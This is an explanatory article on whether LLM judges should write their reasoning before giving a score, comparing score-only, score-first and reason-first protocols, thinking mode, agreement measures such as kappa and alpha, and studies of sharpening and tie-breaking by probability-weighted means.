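# Reasoning Before Scoring in LLM-as-Judge Evaluation of Subjective Responses

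## What does it mean for an LLM judge to reason before it scores?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade text, either by scoring one text or by choosing between two. AI developers use these judges to compare chatbots and to supply the reward when training new ones. A judge can output its grade immediately or write out its reasons first.

It is hard to say whether reasoning before scoring is better, partly because three questions get confused with one another: how well LLM judges grade a given kind of content, whether writing reasons first improves the grades, and whether the written reasons show how the judge reached its grade. A judge's grades might match those of human raters even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with how it chose the grades.

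### What the judge grades

A short program can check a chatbot's multiple-choice answers against a key, but open-ended answers have no key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out that it is extremely hard to write a rule-based program to assess such answers, and that the older automatic measures, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, don't work on them either. Human raters can assess them, but this takes time and money. The researchers therefore proposed using a strong chat model instead, on the grounds that developers had often already trained such models on human preferences.

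The trouble is worst with subjective responses, where competent raters can disagree about quality without any of them being mistaken. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their dog died yesterday and their boss says they should be over it. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry. Your boss probably means well, and keeping busy helps." A judge has to rate, from 1 to 5, how well this reply acknowledges the user's feelings. Two careful raters could reasonably disagree. One might give it a 3 because it opens with sympathy and offers something practical, while another might give it a 1 or a 2 because its second sentence takes the boss's side.

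In pointwise judging, the judge scores one response on its own. In pairwise judging, it sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues mention drawbacks of both. Pairwise judging requires many comparisons because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. Pointwise scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

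Either kind of judge may work from a rubric, which is a set of written criteria, often with a description of each score level. For the bereaved user, a rubric could define 1 as ignoring or dismissing the feelings, 3 as mentioning them in a stock phrase, and 5 as naming the loss and showing some grasp of why the boss's remark hurt. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, observe that such a rubric turns scoring into a multiple-choice question. They also found that judges favour options because of their position in the list, with some leaning towards the first and others towards the last.

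### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Consistency is the degree to which a judge gives the same score when it sees the same response again or in an equivalent form, such as with two candidates swapped or the rubric listed from 5 down to 1. A judge can be consistent without being valid, for example by giving every response a 3. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of deliberately similar answers. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, and adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%. They still left the examples out of their standard prompt, partly because of cost and partly because higher consistency does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

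Nobody can look up the true score of a subjective response, so researchers usually assess a judge's validity by comparing its scores with those of human raters. Much of the literature reports correlation, which shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Pearson's r measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line, while Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use only how the two raters rank the items. A judge that scores every reply one point higher than the humans do has a correlation of 1 with them, even though it never gives the same score. That may be fine for ranking chatbots, but it is a serious flaw if the score decides whether a reply is good enough to send to a grieving person.

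Cohen's kappa starts instead from the share of cases in which two raters give the same label, and corrects it for luck. Say a human and an LLM judge each sort 100 replies into "acknowledges the feelings" and "does not". Both say yes to 60, both say no to 20, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%. But each said yes to 70 replies out of 100, and two raters who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the cases. Kappa divides the agreement beyond luck by the largest amount there could have been:

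(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

If both raters instead say yes to 80 replies and split on the other 20, again ten each way, raw agreement is still 80%. But each rater now says yes to 90 replies, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Raw agreement therefore means little when most replies deserve the same label. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

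Zheng and colleagues report chance levels beside their agreement figures, so these can be similarly corrected for chance. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairwise votes and the experts agreed with one another on 81%, against a chance level of 50%. Corrected for chance, these figures become 0.70 and 0.62. With ties included, agreement was 66% and 63% against a chance level of 33%, or about 0.49 and 0.45 after correction. (This measure is related to kappa but differs from it by assuming equal odds for each verdict, regardless of how often each rater gives that verdict.) The paper's headline claim of over 80% agreement looks much more modest when ties are included.

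*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which compares LLM judges with a legal expert, follows the convention that a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair". It warns that its own kappa values are unreliable because they come from 30 documents and judges that often contradicted one another.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and on a numeric scale it counts a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When alpha among human raters is low, it limits how closely a judge can reasonably be expected to agree with them. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) mention a dataset in which people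 compared news summaries written by humans with summaries written by a model, and the raters' alpha was 0.07.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had both models and human examiners grade essays from the Thai bar exam. Three LLM judges reached an alpha of 0.77 among themselves, against 0.36 for the human reference. The models may grade more carefully, or they may share the same blind spots, since a high alpha is consistent with either.

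### What the judge writes before the score

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A judge's score can therefore depend on the instructions, the rubric, the user's message, the reply, and anything the judge has already generated, but not on anything it generates afterward.

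At that position, the model assigns a probability to each possible score, and these probabilities form its judgement distribution. For the reply to the bereaved user, it might put 5% on a score of 1, 45% on 2, 40% on 3 and 10% on 4. An evaluator can take the most likely score, which is 2, sample a score from the distribution, or average the scores weighted by their probabilities, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 2.55. Text that the judge writes before the score can shift this distribution and can also narrow it, which is called sharpening.

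The simplest protocol is score-only. The prompt contains the conversation and the rubric and ends with an instruction such as "Answer with a single integer from 1 to 5". The judge outputs only a number, such as "3". This takes little compute but leaves no explanation to read. Researchers still use it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its thinking mode off, returns a single integer from 0 to 3 for each text. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for LLM judges, includes a pairwise version, a "vanilla" judge that names the better of two responses and doesn't have to explain its choice.

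A score-first judge outputs the score and then explains it: "3. The reply expresses sympathy and makes a practical suggestion, though it could say more about the loss." The reasons a judge writes out, before or after the score, are its rationale. Here the rationale can't have influenced the 3, because the judge wrote it afterward. One prompt in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) uses this order. It asks GPT-4 for a line containing only two scores, one per assistant, and on the next line for a comprehensive explanation, "avoiding any potential bias". Writing the explanation can't remove any bias from the scores, because GPT-4 has already given them.

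However, the request for an explanation comes before the score and can affect it. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate news summaries under several prompts. For coherence, its ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 with human ratings when it was asked for only a score, and 0.56 when it was asked for a score followed by an explanation. In both cases, the model scored the summaries without first writing any reasons. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose ratings that are easier to explain, and that these are closer to human ratings.

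A more mundane explanation is that almost any change in a prompt's wording changes the scores, and the paper's own data give this some support. When the prompt simply asked how coherent the summary was, with no limit on the form of the answer, ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number, and the correlation was 0.46. Under either explanation, score-only and score-first count as separate protocols.

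A reason-first judge writes its rationale before its score. For the bereaved user, it might write, "The reply says sorry, but it goes straight on to defend the boss, and 'keeping busy helps' treats the grief as something to get past. It never mentions the dog. Score: 2." The model now computes its score from a text that includes these criticisms. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a study of a reasoning puzzle, gives the usual argument for this order, which is that a prompt that makes the model state its conclusion first commits it to an answer before it has generated the reasoning that would inform that answer. This argument is less clearly persuasive here than for a puzzle, where the reasoning can uncover something, because the rationale could just as well have opened with the warmth of "I'm sorry" and ended in a 4.

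A more structured variant has the judge write notes criterion by criterion and then a total. Suppose a reply starts at 1 and earns a point for each of four things:

- It expresses sympathy. (Yes: "I'm sorry.")
- It refers to the death of the dog. (No.)
- It recognises that the boss's remark may have hurt. (No, it excuses the remark.)
- It refrains from urging the user to move on. (No: "keeping busy helps".)

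The total is 2. *ImpRIF* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, in which a judge awards fractions of a point for listed qualities and must give a detailed reason before each score. The evaluator can let the judge write the total, which may then not match its notes, or have a program add up the points. The evaluator can also have the judge score all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding research papers, favours separate scoring because one anomalous score can otherwise affect the others. Xu and colleagues found that when one prompt covers several criteria, changing only their order shifts the scores. Stricter versions of this protocol, known as evidence-locking protocols, make the judge commit to its evidence before it scores.

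### G-Eval and MT-Bench

Two papers from 2023 did much to establish these habits. The first, G-Eval by Liu and colleagues, does not have the judge reason before it scores. This is easy to misremember because G-Eval describes its method as using "chain-of-thoughts", and a chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that a model generates before its final answer.

Liu and colleagues gave the model a description of the task and of one criterion, for example coherence from 1 to 5, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:". Without being shown a summary, the model then wrote a short procedure: read the article, compare the summary with it, and assign a score. To grade a summary, the researchers put the description, criterion, steps, article and summary into one prompt, which ended in a form headed "scores ONLY", and the judge filled in a number. This is score-only judging with longer instructions.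 The steps in one of their prompts include "Provide a brief explanation for your rating", but the form has no field for an explanation.

They used the probability-weighted average described above as the final score. Without it, a single digit such as 3 tended to dominate, and many summaries tied. GPT-4 did not provide its probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 answers per item and used the frequency of each score as an estimate of its probability.

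The generated steps themselves added little. On news summaries, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without. Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with ChatGPT and found that the steps improved the correlation for three qualities of a summary, lowered it for the fourth, and didn't consistently help on dialogue. They remark that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria, which seems a fair explanation for the small effect.

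MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and maths. Its default prompt for single answers asks the judge to give a short explanation before rating the answer from 1 to 10, with the rating in double brackets so a program can find it. The pairwise prompt also asks the judge to compare the answers and explain its reasoning before choosing A, B or a tie. The agreement figures quoted earlier come from reason-first judges like these, so we cannot tell from those figures by themselves what the explanation contributed.

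Zheng and colleagues reserve the name "chain-of-thought judge" for a judge that first solves the user's question itself and then grades the two answers against its solution. They tried it on 10 maths questions, each with the answers in both orders. GPT-4's failures fell from 14 out of 20 to 6, and to 3 when they had the model write its solution separately and then showed it to the judge as a reference. This method has no real equivalent for the bereaved user, because the judge could write a reply to grade against, but a quite different reply might be just as good.

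### Thinking mode

All of the above assumes that everything the judge writes before the score is visible. That was a safe assumption in 2023, but developers have since trained models to produce a chain of thought before their visible output, usually in a separate block. Thinking mode is the setting that turns this on.

Given the score-only prompt for the bereaved user, such a model may go over the apology, the boss and the missing dog at length in its thinking block, consider a 3, and settle on a 2. The visible output is just "2", so anyone who saw only the prompt and the output would classify this as score-only, even though the score came after a page of reasoning. The judges in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) work this way. They run with thinking mode on, and a program uses only the final number after the reasoning block.

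| Visible protocol | What the judge generates before the score, thinking off | The same, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Nothing | Chain of thought |
| Score-first | Nothing | Chain of thought |
| Reason-first | Rationale | Chain of thought, then rationale |
| Criterion notes, then total | Notes | Chain of thought, then notes |

With thinking off, only a reason-first judge has written out reasons before it scores, but with thinking on, a score-first judge has too. If a judge has already decided on a score in its chain of thought, its visible rationale may only defend that score, even when the rationale comes first in the output. This post-hoc rationalisation is the usual complaint against score-first judging.

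Thinking mode is thus a separate variable from visible order, and the two need separate experiments. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave the same prompts to small Qwen 3 models with thinking on and off. Their comparison measures the effect of thinking mode, not the effect of where the visible explanation appears. Many models also offer degrees of thinking. Xu and colleagues turned reasoning off in their Qwen3.5 judges and ran the gpt-oss judges at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A paper's protocol is therefore incomplete if it reports the prompt but not the thinking setting.

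Switching thinking off does not guarantee an unreasoned score either. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on general question answering and looked for reasoning in the visible answers. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit inferences in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers on open-ended tasks from near zero to roughly 40% across five models, while accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

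Lei and colleagues did not test the grading of responses. They found visible reasoning most often on open-ended questions, less often on multiple-choice questions, and least often on yes/no questions. A score from 1 to 5 is close to multiple choice, so judges probably show their reasoning less often than these figures suggest. But an evaluator who wants a true score-only baseline still has to check the raw output for reasoning.

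This weakens the older evidence on whether the explanation should come before or after the score. Chiang and Lee used a version of GPT-3.5 with no thinking mode, so when they compared the two orders, they were comparing reasoned scores with unreasoned ones. If the same two prompts were run on a current model in thinking mode, both scores would follow reasoning. The old difference might shrink or vanish, or it might survive because the prompts still differ in wording and one still puts a visible explanation before the score.

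No published test from 2026 seems to keep thinking mode on and vary only whether the visible explanation or the score comes first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) comes closest, with a passing remark about its judge, OLMo2-32B-IT, an open instruction-tuned model. The judge's prompt came from earlier work and originally asked for an explanation and then a score. Putting the score first gave closer agreement with human annotations, and it cut the tokens per judgement from about 150 to 10 because the explanation could be left out. The remark covers one judge on one task and gives little reason to expect the same result from a model in thinking mode.

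Other recent work addresses the question indirectly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removes the explanation instead of moving it. On hard comparisons, weaker judges then do worse, while a few strong ones hold steady or improve slightly. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares base, short and long prompt designs on newer models. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Terra dropped from 99.6% with the base design to 83.5% with the long one, while GPT-5.5 dropped only from 100% to 98%. Prompt design can evidently still change a recent judge's scores a lot, and by very different amounts in models from the same developer. Testing whether the order of the visible explanation and score has such an effect would require scoring one set of human-rated responses four times, once for each combination of thinking on or off and explanation before or after the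 score.

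## How can reasoning change the score?

Let x stand for everything in the judge's prompt: the instructions, the rubric, the user's message and the reply. Let s be the score and r a rationale. A score-only judge draws its score from p(s | x), the judgement distribution it has immediately after the prompt. A reason-first judge writes a rationale before it gets that far, so its overall chance of giving a particular score is a sum over all the rationales it could have written:

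Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(s | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability that the judge writes rationale r, and p(s | x, r) is the probability that it then gives score s.

This sum need not equal p(s | x). Averaging over every possible explanation is guaranteed to recover the original probability only within a single joint distribution, and here there are two procedures. One uses the model's probability for a digit straight after the prompt, and the other uses its probability for a digit after a paragraph of commentary. Nothing in the way a model computes these probabilities forces them to agree. The prompts also differ, since only one asks for an explanation, so x isn't quite the same in both cases. Reasoning can therefore change the average score, the spread of scores, or both.

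One run of a reason-first judge also reflects only one term of the sum, because the judge writes a single r and the score comes from p(s | x, r) for that r alone. This matters a great deal unless nearly all the likely rationales lead to the same score.

### How a rationale can help or harm

Writing a rationale can help by making the judge check details, such as whether the reply mentions the dog. Writing a line on each criterion can also help, because the judge is then less likely to decide the score from a warm opening before considering the rest of the rubric.

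*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), which examines cases where a model's answers collapse onto one label, suggests a mechanism for this. A model that answers in one token must complete a multi-step deduction to produce that token, whereas written steps spread the deduction over many tokens. The paper calls the connection speculative. The mechanism also seems to fit logic problems better than judgments about whether "keeping busy helps" is a kind thing to say.

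A rationale can distort the score by introducing considerations that aren't in the rubric. The judge might remark that the reply is only two sentences long, or that it doesn't recommend a bereavement counsellor. The rubric covers neither, but both remarks now come just before the score and can lower it.

Reasoning can also commit the judge to one reading of an ambiguous reply. If the rationale begins with the apology, the following sentences will probably build on it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports something similar in four reasoning models that were deciding whether to refuse a request. Once a model had written 20% of its reasoning, different continuations of the same opening nearly always led to the same decision. Refusing a request isn't the same as scoring a reply, and the paper acknowledges that an early decision is not a fault when the request is clear-cut. An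 early decision is more worrying when the reply is ambiguous, because chance may largely determine the opening sentence.

(All this takes for granted that the rationale has some influence on the score, which needs evidence of its own.)

### One reply with two readings

To illustrate how much the choice of reading can matter, suppose a reason-first judge grades the reply to the bereaved user. Its rationale treats the reply as sympathetic with probability 0.6 and as dismissive with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented).

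| Reading | Probability | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.09 |
| Dismissive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 3.18 | 0.868 |

The total variance is the sum of two parts. The part within readings is the average of the two small variances, which is 0.09. The part between readings comes from the distance of each reading's mean from the overall mean:

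0.6 × (3.9 − 3.18)² + 0.4 × (2.1 − 3.18)² = 0.778

So about 90% of the variance comes from which reading the judge happens to write down. An evaluator who inspects the score probabilities after one rationale finds a standard deviation of √0.09 = 0.3 and may well conclude that the judge is nearly certain. But across many runs, the standard deviation is √0.868 = 0.93.

The score-only distribution assumed earlier for the same reply had a mean of 2.55 and a standard deviation of 0.74. With these numbers, reasoning first raises the average score by 0.63. It also reduces the standard deviation that the evaluator can see in any one run from 0.74 to 0.3, but increases the standard deviation across runs to 0.93. Sharpening is the narrowing within a run, and it is easy to mistake for an improvement in consistency.

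The evaluator can average several runs. With eight runs, the standard error of the mean is 0.93/√8 = 0.33, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 87 runs. Using the probability-weighted mean after each rationale, instead of a sampled digit, barely helps. With eight runs the standard error is still 0.31, because this removes only the variance within readings. An evaluator who can see a score-only judge's probabilities can compute its mean from a single pass, with no sampling error. The score-only mean therefore takes less compute, but this doesn't show which mean is closer to human ratings.

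The example assumes that there are only two readings and that every rationale adopts exactly one of them. It also treats the gap between a 2 and a 3 as equal to the gap between a 3 and a 4. Finally, it assumes that the runs are independent and that the software samples each token at random according to its probability. If the software instead always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), the judge should write the same rationale every time. The spread across runs would then be zero, so repeated runs would not reveal the second reading. Averaging also removes only noise. If the judge adopts the sympathetic reading too often, more runs will bring the average closer to the wrong score.

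The assumption that each rationale adopts one reading is probably the weakest. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models how likely various conclusions were, and a manual check of 100 reasoning chains found explicit weighing of alternatives. One model, Gemini-3, also tended to reason for longer about items on which people's answers varied more (correlation 0.50). A judge that behaves like this would write some rationales that mention both the apology and the defence of the boss and lead to a middle score. If half of its rationales did so and always led to a 3, while the other half followed the table, the standard deviation across runs would fall from 0.93 to 0.66. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a run-to-run figure of about 0.60 points for real judges, though on a longer scale.

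Reporting 3.18 as this judge's opinion is also odd, since 3 is the score it gives least often of the three. In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the similar objection that a single score discards the variation in human ratings, so they train judges to reproduce the whole distribution. For a reply that people actually read in two ways, "54% fours and 36% twos" is more informative than 4 or 3.18.

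### The most likely score or the mean?

But most evaluators want one number, and whether an explanation helps depends partly on how they extract it. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. They ran each judge with and without a brief explanation before its judgement, and took either the most likely score or the probability-weighted mean.

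The researchers used two datasets. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one, in four parts named Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. They also used the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the right response, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong one. The researchers tested three formats: scoring each response alone from 1 to 9, scoring both responses in one prompt, or naming the better response. In the two pairwise formats, they ran each pair with the responses in both orders and averaged the results.

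The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each response alone, their accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, was as follows:

| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, without | Mean score, with explanation | Mean score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
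| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Ties account for most of the mean's advantage. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and its mean picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a point, so using the mean on these pairs adds about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs and the mean was right on 69% of those, which accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

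A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used about 20 score levels and still tied on 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied on only 16.1%.

This also suggests why an explanation might hurt. Suppose the judge gives the reply to the bereaved user the score-only distribution above, and gives a second reply, "Cheer up, it was only a dog", 30% on 1 and 70% on 2. The most likely score is 2 for both, but the means are 2.55 and 1.7, so the mean ranks them correctly. Now suppose the judge writes a rationale for each reply and then puts 95% on 2 for both. The means become almost equal, and most of the information that separated the replies is lost. The most likely score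 is still 2 for both, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would see no change. In the experiment, removing the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when using the mean, but only 1.4 points when using the most likely score.

In the two formats where judges gave scores, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases (four judges, two formats and five test sets, counting the parts of RewardBench separately). The three small models account for 24 of those 30. GPT-4o's mean was more accurate without an explanation in six of its ten cases, with one exact tie. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time, this was true on only two of the five test sets, and on the Chat part of RewardBench its mean was right 97.1% of the time with an explanation and 94.3% without. These results are fairly strong evidence against explanations for small judges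 of that period, but weak evidence against them for a strong judge.

### Does sharpening explain the loss?

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm in the small models to sharpening, and they found narrower score distributions after an explanation in every setting they measured. When GPT-4o scored single RewardBench responses, an explanation reduced the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length, or from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the scale from 1 to 9. For Llama, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060 of the scale's length.

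GPT-4o's distribution narrowed more than Llama's, yet the explanation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.6 points and Llama's by 6.6. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's standard deviation fell from 0.116 to 0.041 while its accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with the explanation. So narrowing can't be harmful in itself. Plausibly, it lowers accuracy when the rationale narrows the distribution around a bad score, and weaker models write more rationales that do this. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which narrowing improved performance on numerical problems, where there is one right answer to narrow down to.

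These standard deviations correspond to the 0.3 in the bereavement example, not the 0.93. The researchers used greedy decoding for the explanations, so each figure measures the spread of scores that might follow one particular rationale, not how far a different rationale would have moved them. The accuracy comparison is limited in the same way because it compares the mean of p(s | x) with the mean of p(s | x, r) for a single r. Averaging over several sampled rationales might recover some of the lost accuracy, but it would take several times as much compute.

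The researchers tested accuracy only on MT-Bench pairs with unanimous human votes, which excluded the contested pairs most like subjective responses. They used the full set for a second measure, the squared error between the judge's preference and the average human vote. For judges without explanations, the mean had a lower error than the most likely score, 0.097 against 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.104 against 0.142 for Llama. The case for the mean therefore extends to contested pairs, at least for those two models.

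### When small judges need the explanation

The result reversed when the judge only had to name the better response, and all three small models did better with an explanation. Using the mean, removing the explanation lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 74.2% to 68.6% for Llama and from 63.9% to 59.1% for Mistral. Prometheus fell from 69.7% to 48.8% on RewardBench and from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the explanation, GPT-4o improved slightly on RewardBench (88.6% to 90.5%) and got slightly worse on MT-Bench (87.3% to 85.9%).

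Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts at once is harder for a model, so for a small judge the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost to sharpening. Results from the third format support this. When Prometheus scored both responses in the same prompt, again with no explanation, its accuracy on MT-Bench was 80.9%. Writing two scores seems to have provided most of the benefit of a written comparison, and the researchers suggest treating those scores as an intermediate step of reasoning.

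### Do the findings hold for newer judges?

All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and none has a thinking mode. No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison on newer models. The existing evidence supports using the mean more clearly than leaving out the explanation.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found the same problem with ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and a higher or equal score in 92.6%, so over 42% of pairs were ties. They told judges to output only a rating and took the probability-weighted mean of the possible ratings. On tests with pairs of responses, this generally matched or beat an ordinary sampled rating from 1 to 10, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy.

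But the method failed completely for Prometheus, which didn't follow the instruction to give only a rating. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Prometheus gained more than any other judge from dropping the explanation. This sharp reversal within one family of judges suggests that prompt wording matters a lot here. The mean also depends on the quality of the probabilities, and Girrbach and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B's were poorly calibrated.

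Jayarao and colleagues later found that small Qwen 3 judges did better on RewardBench with thinking on. This partly differs from the earlier result on explanations but doesn't contradict it, because they varied thinking mode rather than a brief visible explanation.

For a judge in thinking mode, reading the score probabilities from one run won't recover much of the spread, because the chain of thought may already have concentrated them on one score, so the evaluator has to repeat the run. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends using the full distribution of repeated judgements instead of a majority vote, because a narrow split is different from a strong consensus. If eight runs on the bereavement reply gave five 4s and three 2s, a majority vote would return 4 and hide the disagreement, while the mean would be 3.25.

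### An earlier question can act like a rationale

Text can change a score without being an explanation. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had LLM judges rate explanations of why a rule system had turned down someone's request. In one example, a family applying for public housing is told that its assets are over the limit. This is true, but the family also owns a suitable home, which separately disqualifies it, so if it fixes only its assets it will be refused again. Arunkumar computed from the rules whether changing the facts named in an explanation could get the request approved, then checked how well the judges' ratings tracked this.

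In one prompt, the judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the stated reasons were true, whether acting on them would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that works gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

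OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated 700 explanations, and its overall quality rating had an AUROC of 0.94 when one prompt contained all the questions. When Arunkumar asked each question in a separate call, the AUROC dropped to 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.91. The rating for whether the advice would work stayed about the same, at 0.96 in the joint prompt and 0.97 alone. Arunkumar concludes that some of the quality rating's performance in the joint prompt came from the question before it.

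In the joint prompt, Luna scored whether the advice would work before it rated quality, and that first score could affect the quality rating just as a rationale would. But the judge may have learned what to look for from the wording of the earlier question alone. The experiment removed the question and the answer together, so it can't separate their effects.

The lower figure also doesn't mean that the separate quality rating was worse. That rating may also reflect whether the explanation is clear or considerate, which would make it track the success of the advice less closely. The same problem would arise with the bereaved user if a prompt first asked whether the reply urges the user to move on and then asked how warm it is. The warmth score might partly repeat the first answer. An evaluator who wants to measure warmth separately should ask about it in its own call.

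## Do reason-first scores agree better with human judgement?

A rationale can change a score without bringing it closer to the one a person would give. Reasoning first usually makes judges more accurate when they can work out which answer is right, as in mathematics. There is much less evidence that it improves agreement with people on other content. The oldest experiments compare explanations placed before and after the score, later ones compare judges with thinking mode on and off, and the newest study judges trained to reason.

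### Explanation before or after the score

Besides the score-only and score-first prompts discussed earlier, Chiang and Lee gave ChatGPT a reason-first prompt, which told it to analyse the text and then rate it. The model rated four qualities of news summaries and four qualities of replies in conversations. Its ratings had these Pearson correlations with human ratings:

| Quality | Score-only | Score-first | Reason-first |
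|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: coherence | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Summary: factual consistency | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Summary: fluency | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Summary: relevance | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Reply: naturalness | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Reply: coherence | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Reply: engagingness | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Reply: use of the supplied facts | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

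On average, reason-first beat score-only by 0.17, and score-first beat score-only by 0.12. So about 70% of the benefit of reason-first came from asking for an explanation, whether it came before or after the score.

Putting the explanation first added the remaining 0.05, and Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. Kendall's tau for the summaries averages 0.36 in both orders, which gives even less reason to prefer one. For the conversations, the paper prints the same four values of tau for both orders, to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Chiang and Lee advised always asking for an explanation, and perhaps averaging ratings from the two orders.

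Wang and colleagues later found that explanations made small judge models perform worse when they scored responses one at a time. Their study used different models and a different procedure from Chiang and Lee's. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 sampled outputs per item under every prompt, so their final ratings didn't depend on a single rationale.

### Harsher scores are not necessarily better ones

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested the order of score and reasons on dialogues written by a language model. They sorted the dialogues into 25 sets, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. Four versions of GPT then rated each set from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times under each prompt. One group of prompts gave the judge a template for its answer, and the mean ratings were:

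| Judge | Score-only | Score-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 6.18 | 6.76 | 7.99 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Three of the four judges gave lower ratings when they wrote their reasons first. The older GPT-4 instead raised its mean rating by 2.08 points, although it wrote similar reasons in both orders. The newer GPT-4's ratings barely changed.

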